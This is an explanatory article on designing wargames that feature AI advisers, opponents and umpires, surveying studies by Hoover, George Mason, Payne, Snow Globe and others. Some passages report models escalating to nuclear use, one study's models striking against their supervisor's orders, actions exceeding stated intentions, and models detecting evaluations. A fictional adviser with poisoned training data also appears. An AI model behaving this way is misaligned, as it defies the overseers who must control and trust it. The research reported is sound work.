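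That last gap became a problem when Keating played a version from the Chinese side in autumn 2025. His group kept a human in the loop, so a person had to give the final order, but the system still fired on an American ship. Unless players learn how that happened, one may blame the machine for not following its settings while another blames an officer for approving a bad target. They would then give different advice about what to do next.

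### What the human teams did, and how many there were

Accounts of the game differ on its size. The published version of *Human vs. Machine* reports 107 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or universities, in 21 teams. A later preprint of *Human vs. Machine* reports 214 people in 48 teams. Both figures exclude simulated players. The Hoover archive lists what appears to be the same game, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, with sessions from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024. Most likely, the researchers kept running sessions after analysing the first 21 teams, and the larger sample includes the smaller. The number of teams matters more for judging the evidence than the number of people, because each team filled in one response form.

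Among the first 21 teams, China's behaviour changed what players recommended, while the crew's training made no detectable difference. The weapon's stated accuracy seemed to make some difference, but the effect was not significant at the researchers' 95 per cent confidence level. With only about five teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the analysis could easily miss a real effect, and more than doubling the sample could change these results. Anyone citing the result should say which version it comes from.

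### What the model-played teams did

The researchers also had language models play the game. A single model received the briefing and the backgrounds of six imaginary players, wrote a discussion among them and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up, ten for each of the eight combinations of treatments. The published version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For 13 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. For GPT-4, the number was 8. Differences are harder to detect with few human teams, so these counts may overstate the agreement. The remaining actions differed consistently. GPT-3.5 was more willing than people to let the weapon fire on its own, while GPT-4 preferred to let it choose targets and leave the firing to a person. Both models responded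 clearly to the stated accuracy, unlike the first human teams.

The simulated discussions were poor imitations of a meeting. Players spoke about once each and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the actions. But GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

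The paper's measure of aggressiveness is less useful for questions about AI. It subtracts the number of calming actions from the number of aggressive ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their sorting is subjective. They count automatic fire as aggressive, but also full human control of targeting and firing, and gathering foreign intelligence. So a team that trusted the weapon completely could get the same score as a team that refused to let it choose a target.

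A game at George Mason University gave nearly the opposite picture of GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a single session in December 2023 that used an adapted Hoover scenario without the AI weapon. GPT-4 and a team of nine people separately advised the president, and staff playing China responded to each. The human team threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through a blockade, while GPT-4 kept recommending diplomacy and defence. China backed down when facing the human team but seized two Taiwanese islands when facing GPT-4. However, the staff playing China had heard some of the human team's deliberations, and one session is too few to tell whether the results came from the model's style or from luck.

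The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different prompts, options and opponents, but they do make it unsafe to write "language models are aggressive" into a specification. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds, according to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). A designer who wants an aggressive AI adviser can cite that result, along with the models and the date.

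### What an accuracy figure tells a player

Describing a weapon as "95 to 99 per cent accurate" gives a player little to act on, because the figure combines two mistakes with very different consequences. If 2 of every 100 vessels near the carrier are hostile, software that labels every vessel harmless is 98 per cent accurate but never stops an attack. Missing an attacker may lead to American deaths, and shooting at fishermen may start a war. The president's first priority is to protect American lives and the third is to avoid war, so a deputy needs both error rates to weigh one risk against the other.

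The number of decisions also matters. If the system made one judgement on each of 300 incidents in those three days, it would make about three mistakes at 99 per cent accuracy and about 90 at 70 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, the chance of no mistakes is only about 5 per cent, assuming that mistakes are independent. Only some mistakes would lead to shooting at the wrong people, but a player who worked this out would expect trouble from either version of the weapon.

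This may partly explain why the figure had so little effect on the first human teams. Experts may also refuse to hand over lethal decisions however accurate the system is said to be. Every group in Keating's session kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis worsened, despite assurances that the system was 95 per cent accurate. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving some teams the two error rates and the expected number of mistakes per day.

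### How often an alarm is true

For a warning system, players also need the base rate, which is how often attacks happen at all. Take an alarm that detects 99 per cent of attacks and sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of quiet periods. Attacks occur in 1 period in 10,000. Over a million periods there will be 100 attacks, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. There will also be 999,900 quiet periods, and it will sound in 9,999 of those. Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are true, or about 1 per cent. As a formula:

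P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

An official who hears "99 per cent" and concludes that an attack is almost certain overestimates the probability by a factor of about a hundred. Designers should not assume that scepticism is always right, though, because wargames are usually set in a crisis, when attacks are more likely. If the base rate rises to 1 period in 100, the same alarm is correct half of the time. Whether a player who acts on the alarm is careless or sensible therefore depends on the base rate, which few briefings include.

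If a second sensor has the same error rates and fails for unrelated reasons, the probability that an attack is under way rises from 1 per cent after one alarm to about 50 per cent after both, at the original base rate. If both sensors depend on the same satellite, the second alarm may add no information. The specification therefore has to state what the sensors share, or the players cannot know how much weight to give the second alarm.

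Players can learn the wrong rate of true alarms from exercises. A false alarm makes for a short game, so designers are tempted to make every alarm true. An officer who knows nothing about the tool and attends five such exercises sees five true alarms. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short run of successes, adds one success and one failure to that record, which gives 6 in 7. The officer would then put the chance that the next alarm is true at 86 per cent, when the right figure for the tool just described is 1 per cent in quiet times.

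A game in which the machine always fails has the same defect in reverse. Anyone who has played the Hoover game knows that the weapon will misfire, and so do the colleagues they have told. The title AI GONE AWRY also gives away the failure, so it is best kept from players until the debrief. Organisers who run a scenario repeatedly can draw lots before each session to decide whether the alarm is true. For a single session, they can give players a log of the tool's past alarms, most of them false. Either way, they should explain in the debrief that alarms were far more common in the game than they would be in real use.

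### How specifications age

An accurate specification of a simulated AI can become wrong within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A designer specifying a hostile AI that month could reasonably have let it break into a weak network about one time in three and never into a strong one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from 1 December, reports that those two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest test network in every completed run, without human help. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

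"Succeeds every time" would still be a poor description of the AI in most scenarios. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test conditions. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although automated protection was running. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Speed needs the same care. A designer who relied on Shanklin's headline would write "five hours" into the scenario, but Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

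AISI also estimates how fast AI cyber capability is growing. It measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long human experts take to do them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. If an exercise takes a year to prepare, the length would grow nearly threefold in that time at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one. Newer models have since improved faster than both estimates. A scenario about a poorer rival needs a different starting point, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

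These measurements concern cyber attack and may be a poor guide to missile warning. Public evidence on tools that armed forces already use mostly covers what the tools do, with little on how well they do it. Keating describes Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and which the United States has used to pass Ukraine dozens of potential Russian targets a day. For Lavender, an Israeli system that identified Hamas targets in Gaza, some reports suggest an error rate of around 10 per cent. This is again a single figure, with no separate rate for the people the system missed. A designer can take a tool's role and inputs from such reports but will have to assume most of its error rates.

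Military systems may also change more slowly than the leading models. If a navy freezes a design in 2024 and fields it in 2027, the specification should give the simulated system 2024 abilities, because newer ones would make the exercise less realistic. The document should therefore state the reference system's date.

Players' expectations change too. The Hoover sessions ran for fifteen months with AI in the news throughout, and Schneider told Keating that the game had lately "felt a little bit less like science fiction". By late September 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) had described a real flare-up between the two countries. Teams that read identical briefings a year apart may imagine different AI systems, so organisers should record each session's date and check for drift before pooling the results.

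### A specification for a fictional adviser

The specification below is for an AI adviser to the fictional cabinet, in an exercise about whether officials check a machine's warning before acting on it. The designer wrote it on 5 December 2026. Lines that depend on current technology are due for review on 26 April 2027, after one doubling time of 4.7 months. That interval is borrowed from cyber research and serves only as a cautious default. Lines that depend on the fictional country's laws and habits can wait a year.

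| Line | Specification | Source or assumption | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | At the start of each six-hour watch, estimates the chance of a missile attack during it. Above 50 per cent, sounds an alarm and recommends one of four written responses | Assumption, from the scenario | 5 December 2027 |
| Inputs | Satellite images, drone video and radar tracks. No newspapers or diplomatic reports | Keating on Maven for the mix of sensors; the omissions are assumptions | 26 April 2027 |
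| Accuracy | In a crisis, detects 9 attacks in 10 and sounds falsely in 1 quiet watch in 20. One watch in 50 brings an attack, so about 27 per cent of alarms are true | Assumption | 26 April 2027 |
| Kinds of error | Mistakes large drills for attacks, and repeats the mistake for as long as the drill lasts. Misses launchers that stay still | Assumption, for a former warning officer to check | 26 April 2027 |
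| Speed | Takes 40 minutes to revise an estimate after new data arrive | Assumption | 26 April 2027 |
| Stated confidence | Displays 85 per cent at a typical alarm, far above the true rate. Players can open a log of past alarms | Assumption, chosen to see who opens the log | 26 April 2027 |
| Explanations | Lists the three sensor readings that raised the estimate most. Answers typed questions, and leans towards the answer that a question suggests | AISI, April 2026, for the effect of phrasing; its size is an assumption | 26 April 2027 |
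| Behaviour under attack | The neighbour has poisoned some training data, so one type of decoy launcher always raises the estimate | AISI, October 2025, for plausibility; the decoy is an assumption | 26 April 2027 |
| Who can switch it off | The duty officer, within a minute and without asking the cabinet. Human analysts then need two hours for a first estimate. The adviser has no link to weapons | Assumption, from the fictional country's law | 5 December 2027 |

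Players are given only the task, the inputs, the speed and the rule for switching the adviser off. They can discover the rest of the page from the log, the adviser's answers or their own checks. Most of the lines on the page are assumptions, which is normal for a system that does not exist, but the result depends on some of them. If the April review found that tools of this kind now give a false alarm in only 1 quiet watch in 100, about 65 per cent of alarms would be true. An official who looked prudent in the March session for waiting for confirmation would then have been risking the bombers.

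## Using a real language model inside the exercise

A live language model can serve in an exercise as an adviser, an opponent (like the one NATO attachés faced in the National Security Institute's Arctic game) or an umpire. The same mistake has different consequences in each role. Suppose that in the missile crisis the model invents a border treaty. If it is the adviser, an alert official can catch the mistake. If it is the opponent, the invention could pass for a government's bluff. If it is the umpire, the treaty becomes part of the fictional world, and every player has to treat it as real.

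### How a model produces a move

Imagine that a language model plays the president of the neighbouring country. In a typical set-up, each move takes five steps.

1. Software assembles a text for the model. It begins with the scenario and a role description, such as "a proud leader who faces an election".
2. The software adds a record of earlier turns. The model has no other memory of the game, so if the record covers only the last five turns, a promise from turn one has no influence on turn seven.
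3. The software adds a question. It may be open ("What do you do?") or come with a menu of permitted actions.
4. The model writes a reply. The process is partly random, so the same text can lead to different moves.
5. The software picks the move out of the reply and passes it to the umpire.

Changing any of these steps changes how the president behaves. Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to simulate two fictional countries that both wanted the same province, with 20 runs for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in 4 when one leader was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. The hawks' instructions accepted starting a war, so the result mostly confirms that the model followed its role. A report that gave only the model's name would have omitted the instructions that led to these different outcomes.

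The model can also depart from its assigned role. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, found that Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, often leaned towards negotiation even when its role called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. The same description of an aggressive president could therefore produce a milder leader with Mistral 7B than with GPT-3.5.

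Such a study tests the model, role, record, question and software together. Organisers should keep the full prompts, the exact model version and the date of every run. Developers sometimes update a hosted model during a study, and League and Dawson recommend working closely with the developer or storing a model locally. A stored model stays the same, but it may be older than the one real decision-makers use.

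### Snow Globe's AI assistants

The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation and In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, have used Snow Globe to study how intelligence officers might work with AI advisers. In an early trial, the advisers ran on Mistral 7B, which had no knowledge of events after 2022. Several participants asked about current events, got poor answers and became frustrated. Brennan and colleagues suspect that the participants' expectations came from using ChatGPT. For the main game, in April 2025, the organisers switched to the much larger GPT-4o and handed out a guide with sample prompts. Because they made both changes together, it is impossible to tell from the game which one helped.

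In April, six participants worked out a response to a crisis among countries with fictional names. They picked their assistants from six characters: Pacifist, Aggressor, Tactician, Strategist, Detail Oriented and Big Picture. They used the assistants to understand the scenario, look up facts, compare courses of action and draft recommendations. In a survey afterwards, respondents rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all agreed that it "seemed accurate".

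These figures come from very few people. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so some participants probably did not answer. The published numbers all fit four respondents, in which case "three-quarters" would mean three people. "Seemed accurate" also measures perceived realism. GPT-4o had only a little background on the fictional countries and made up the rest of their foreign relations. Brennan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an assistant in a wargame has to blend fact with fiction. Such invention keeps the story moving, but organisers can't use the game to test whether officers notice false information unless they first write down what is true in the fictional world.

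The chat logs are more informative. Only one participant, who had much more prompting experience than the others, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. One participant is weak evidence, but a larger game could recruit experienced and inexperienced users and count how often each group asks for them. It should also assign the assistants at random. If players choose their own, those who already favour force may pick the Aggressor, and the organisers could mistake their preference for the assistant's influence.

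### GPT-4 as a security council

The George Mason game of December 2023 is an early case of a model making decisions itself. GPT-4 kept recommending diplomacy, while a human team took a harder line. GPT-4 played every member of the committee from a generic role, with no information about the people in the human team. It sometimes ignored parts of a question. The staff chose not to ask again, to keep the game realistic, so Jaffer and Jones do not know whether a second request would have produced a full answer. A real official would probably have repeated the question, so the attempt at realism may have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was.

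GPT-4 also proposed measures that the human team had missed, such as evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. In the debrief, team members said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had raised them. But during a crisis they might not have read the list at all, since Brennan and colleagues saw long answers discourage players even when the content was valuable. Researchers could test the team's prediction by giving GPT-4's list to half of a set of human teams.

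The result is also harder to interpret because Americans played China. Their decision to attack the islands when they faced GPT-4 reflects an American idea of how Beijing responds to caution.

### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* used newer models and many more games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a larger army. The seven scenarios ranged from a test of alliance loyalty to fear of a first strike.

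On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but the software rated each action from −95 to 1,000. A panel showed each model what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and major deceptions stayed on display for longer.

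The table gives the main results. Wins exclude each model's game against itself. The other columns cover 14 appearances per model, including both sides of that game.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
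| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 | 5 | 2, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Payne's best-known figure is that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). This counts any game with an action rated 450 or higher. Two of the actions above that threshold only threaten strikes on cities, so the figure may include a game in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser action that became all-out war under the game's accident rule, which occasionally raises a nuclear-level action by one to three steps.

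No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, not even a symbolic one. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may be a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities also counted for far less until one side had crossed the threshold for tactical use, which gave both sides a reason to cross it. The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One warned that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another told a threatened government that "all options must be considered".

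Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that identical briefings led to very different play. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it cannot show how much nuclear use would remain under a different scoring rule, because all 21 games used the same one.

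The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. GPT-5.2's highest-rated action in each game had a median rating of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and Payne concludes that time pressure transformed the model's behavior. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, including the feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

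### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, let the AI players in their border-crisis wargame set their own aims and describe their moves in their own words. The two sides did not go to war, even after the designers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The designers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

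League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by a game cause the escalation, not a disposition in the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since it had neither assigned goals nor a menu. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation, and the evidence supports that conclusion much better than their suspicion.

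Separating the possible causes takes experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Players set their own aims, or the designer assigns one | Nuclear use rises when the designer assigns a goal |
| Menu | Free text, or a list of actions | Nuclear use rises with the list |
| Scoring rule | Escalation gains territory, or does not | Nuclear use falls when escalation stops paying |
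| Prompt | Wording, role or language | The same model escalates in one version and not in another |
| Model | Versions and developers | Models differ under every set of rules |

League and Dawson would first test goals and menus, using one scenario, one fixed model version and a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, each of the four combinations would get 75. All four are necessary because the two features may interact. Suppose nuclear weapons appear in 10 of 75 runs for each of three combinations, but in 50 of 75 when the players have both an assigned goal and a menu. Neither feature alone would raise the rate, so a study that tested them separately would miss the effect. Their first experiment leaves out the scoring rule, although Payne's design gives an obvious reason to suspect that it matters too.

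*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) used this approach in a much simpler setting. Seven models played a three-agent game under five rules about who bears the consequences when things go wrong. The method carries over to diplomacy, but the results do not, because the agents could not talk or form coalitions. All of Payne's games were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines the effect of the prompt by testing whether a model shows more restraint in another language.

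More runs of a single model cannot replace these comparisons. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing a steak with his thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong figure. To detect a bias, researchers need to compare the model with something outside it, and League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players. None is a complete solution. There has been no nuclear war between states to compare with, and models may repeat the history in their training data. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the map.

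### Objections to the nuclear studies

Panda and Reddie (2026), among the strongest critics of games between language models, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating them as wargames is a "category error", because a wargame is a method for studying how people think. They argue that these games yield data about language models and hardly any about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree that the games provide little evidence about human leaders, but reply that models will increasingly advise the people who decide, so anyone studying those decisions needs to know what the models tend to recommend.

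In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels most of its actions went beyond what it had announced. A ministry that planned to let a model draft its messages to an adversary would want to know whether its own prompts produce the same pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a study of twelve models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. It adds that no method yet exists for verifying that a model will not escalate catastrophically in military use. A game cannot provide that assurance either, but it can reveal a failure before deployment.

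Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. They add that states exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while the doubts officials voice in private rarely reach the training data. Schneider, who leads the Hoover games, also blames the training data, according to The Decoder, but says nobody really knows the reason.

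Training texts are a plausible influence but cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 presumably learned from much the same strategic literature and yet kept recommending talks in the George Mason game. Later training may explain part of the difference. In a test of five models summarised by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the most escalatory model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. This is weak evidence, because that one model may have differed from the others in many ways. Payne suggests that this kind of training made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that a deadline could overcome the restraint. Panda and Reddie credit him with nearly the opposite idea, that the training produces escalation.

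The format of a game may also encourage escalation in people. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites 2021 research by Emery that found computer-assisted wargames led to more rational play but also more nuclear use. If human players also escalate under Payne's rules, the rules cause much of the escalation. Having a few dozen people play his scenarios would be one of the most useful checks on his results.

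### Models as umpires

In the 2026 academic year, some seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026). A model can rule on any move within seconds. Snow Globe's umpire receives the players' plans and an instruction to combine them into a coherent account of the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction made the umpire produce events that no player had planned, such as riots.

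The same freedom causes errors. Hogan and Brennen's umpire sometimes repeated its earlier results and sometimes made up plans for the players. In the missile crisis, the cabinet might order the bombers to disperse and then read in the next update that it had also closed the border. The neighbour would respond to the closure, and an analyst reading the log later could mistake the closure for the cabinet's decision.

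Good writing can also influence a model's rulings. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) compares model umpires in a role-playing game with human experts. It counts a "false pass" when the umpire lets an action succeed without the dice roll the rules require, and a "false check" when the umpire requires a roll for an action that should succeed without one. In a crisis exercise, an official who writes "repair the radar" might have to roll, while a colleague who writes that "veteran engineers labour through the night under blackout" gets the radar back at once, so the exercise would partly measure participants' prose style.

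A model umpire's rulings may also be inconsistent. In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein took 378 actions from nine games with scripted players and had different umpires rule on them using the same dice rolls. Each player had stated the odds of success. In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the action needed at least 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so it succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own standard, required 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

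Epstein then ran the same umpires again. When Gemini and another model, Claude Opus 5, started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it, they reversed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes on the second run. When they set the number themselves, they reversed 14 to 16 per cent. Replacing one model with the other reversed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. An organiser should therefore decide how much freedom to give the umpire before choosing a model.

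A panel of four models did not solve the problem. It departed from the rulebook on 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Total successes rose by only 8, so anyone who checked just the overall success rate would have missed most of the changes. The models could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement among the models did not predict which outcomes would change.

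### Making rulings checkable

Written rules and recorded reasons help with model umpires as with human ones, and organisers can also limit how far the model may depart from a rule. Before the exercise, organisers can take 40 moves from a trial game and have the model rule on them twice with the same dice. At Epstein's rates, about six outcomes would change if the model ruled freely, and one or two if it started from a rulebook. A much higher number would be a reason to rewrite the rules.

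Organisers can also count the rulings behind each finding. In Epstein's material, the finding that a new generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings across the nine games. Every umpire that ruled a second time changed the number of games in which this finding appeared. Another finding depended on 190 rulings, and its count changed in only one rerun, where it lost one game out of nine. Epstein recommends publishing these counts with the umpire's method, the exact model and software, the instructions, the rate of reversals and the results of a human check.

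These results don't show which rulings are correct, because a model that always kept the rulebook's number would be perfectly consistent even if the rulebook were wrong. Epstein had no comparison with human umpires, who might reverse themselves just as often. He also tested only one scenario, in an exercise from his own organisation.

Software can protect a game against persuasive writing by having ordinary code, rather than a language model, decide what happens. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one model translates the player's words into an operation from a short fixed list. Code then works out the result, and a second model describes it without adding any facts that a player could act on. A log stores the player's words next to the operation, so a reviewer can find translation errors. In the missile crisis, both requests to mend the radar would become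 the same "repair" order with the same odds. The drawback is that players can't do anything outside the list, such as ring the neighbouring president's sister. For a free-form crisis game, a sensible compromise is to let code handle forces, distances and time, and to leave diplomacy to a human umpire, with the model suggesting possible outcomes.

### When a live model is the wrong machine

Even a well-behaved live model may differ from the system it represents. A military adviser built on a commercial model could search classified reports, run its own calculations, be trained further on staff papers and differ from the public version in which requests it refuses. GPT-4 had none of these additions in the George Mason game, and members of the human team suspected that its built-in safeguards explained its caution. A defence ministry might have those safeguards changed, which could change what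 the adviser recommends in the same crisis. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

The fictional adviser specified earlier needs 40 minutes to revise an estimate and mistakes large drills for attacks. A general-purpose model in the same role would answer within seconds and might point out, without prompting, that armies hold drills. Instructing the model to make the specified mistakes is unreliable. It is safer to have a prepared table supply every estimate and error, and to use the live model only to answer typed questions from the three sensor readings that the adviser is supposed to display. Before each session, the organisers can ask the model the same twenty questions and count the answers that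 break the specification.

Sometimes the reference system is itself a commercial model, such as the ChatGPT that the American general in South Korea consulted. The organisers can then use that model in the exercise, provided they match its version, settings and internet access.

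## Asking participants whether the AI is realistic

Organisers can compare a simulated AI with the system it represents when that system is a commercial model. They cannot do this for the cabinet's missile-warning adviser, which represents a system that does not exist, but they can still ask participants whether the AI seemed realistic. The answers measure perceived realism, and their value depends on how the organisers ask and what the participants know.

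### Ratings, debriefs, notes and questions during play

A rating form is easy to administer and gives organisers scores to compare between sessions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025), players had up to 20 minutes in virtual reality to decide whether a suspect was guilty. They then filled in three standard questionnaires, including one on the believability of virtual characters, and rated a few extra statements. One statement was that the response times had harmed realism. A designer who sees strong agreement with that statement knows what to fix, whereas a low score for "realism" could have many causes.

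*UXSim* (2026) divides realism into plausibility, coherence and human-likeness. Ten graduate students read records of two programs that imitate a person searching for information. The first program followed fixed rules, and the second wrote out its reasoning. The second scored 4.4 against 2.1 for plausibility, 4.6 against 2.5 for coherence and 4.1 against 1.9 for human-likeness. Many students liked how it changed its approach after a bad search. Human-likeness is a sensible goal for a program that imitates people, but a high human-likeness score would be a bad sign in a missile-warning tool.

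Ratings can also miss differences between systems. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), 33 people rated two versions of a detective game, one of which gave the language model more freedom. There was no statistically significant difference on any of the nine questions, including those on consistent personality and memory, where a freer model might do worse. The two versions may have been equally good in those respects, or the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

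Participants are usually the organisers' guests. They may hope to be invited back, and the person who built the AI may be at the table, so they may rate its realism four out of five simply out of gratitude or politeness. Anonymous forms help, and so does asking for the least realistic thing the AI did, because participants can answer that without seeming rude.

A form filled in at the end also depends on memory, and people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. If the adviser behaves sensibly for four turns and absurdly in the fifth, the fifth may determine the score. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a remedy. After 40 rounds of a task with human and AI partners, each participant saw messages from a sample of their own rounds and answered questions about each one. An organiser could print three of the adviser's outputs,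 chosen at random from different turns, and ask about each separately.

A debrief lets participants give reasons and organisers ask what they meant by "unrealistic". But the most senior person often speaks first and the others adjust, so participants should write down their answers before anyone talks. Time is also short, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Data Collection and Management Plan* describes wargaming teams scrambling to interview key players before they leave. Some reasons never come out, because players bring professional beliefs that, according to War on the Rocks, may not come up explicitly in interviews. An officer who spent years with a radar that constantly gave false alarms may find a quiet system odd without being able to explain why.

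Observers can record reactions that nobody asked for, such as a laugh when the adviser displays 85 per cent, but they mostly write down what their instructions tell them to look for. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues had notetakers track the issues participants struggled with, and the capabilities and plans they wanted. A muttered "no AI would do that" fits none of those categories. Report writers can also leave reactions out, and they are unlikely to tell a sponsor who paid for the simulated AI that a general laughed at it. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider contrasts the verbatim notes of American games in the 1960s, which preserved General Curtis LeMay's frustrated talk of bombing the enemy into the Stone Age, with today's polished summaries for sponsors.

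Asking participants for their opinions during play records those opinions before the ending can influence them. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played a series of games and after each game answered questions about two AI advisers, including whether either had made a completely incorrect suggestion. They could reply that they had not paid attention, which is useful because inattentive players would otherwise guess. But repeated questions about realism remind players that the crisis is invented and encourage them to look for faults. One or two questions between turns are probably enough.

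Organisers can compare any of these answers with what participants did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) checked the logs to see whether people who reported using an AI assistant had done so, and filtered out inconsistent cases. If an official rates the adviser's explanations as highly realistic but never opened one, organisers should set that rating aside.

Few exercises publish realism ratings. Smith and colleagues mainly report what participants discussed, as do Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports an average rating of 8.10 out of 10 from 47 experts, but they rated the plausibility of computer-generated scenarios, not of an AI system within a scenario. An organiser whose AI adviser scores 3.8 out of 5 for realism therefore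 has almost nothing to compare that score with.

### The George Mason Arctic wargame

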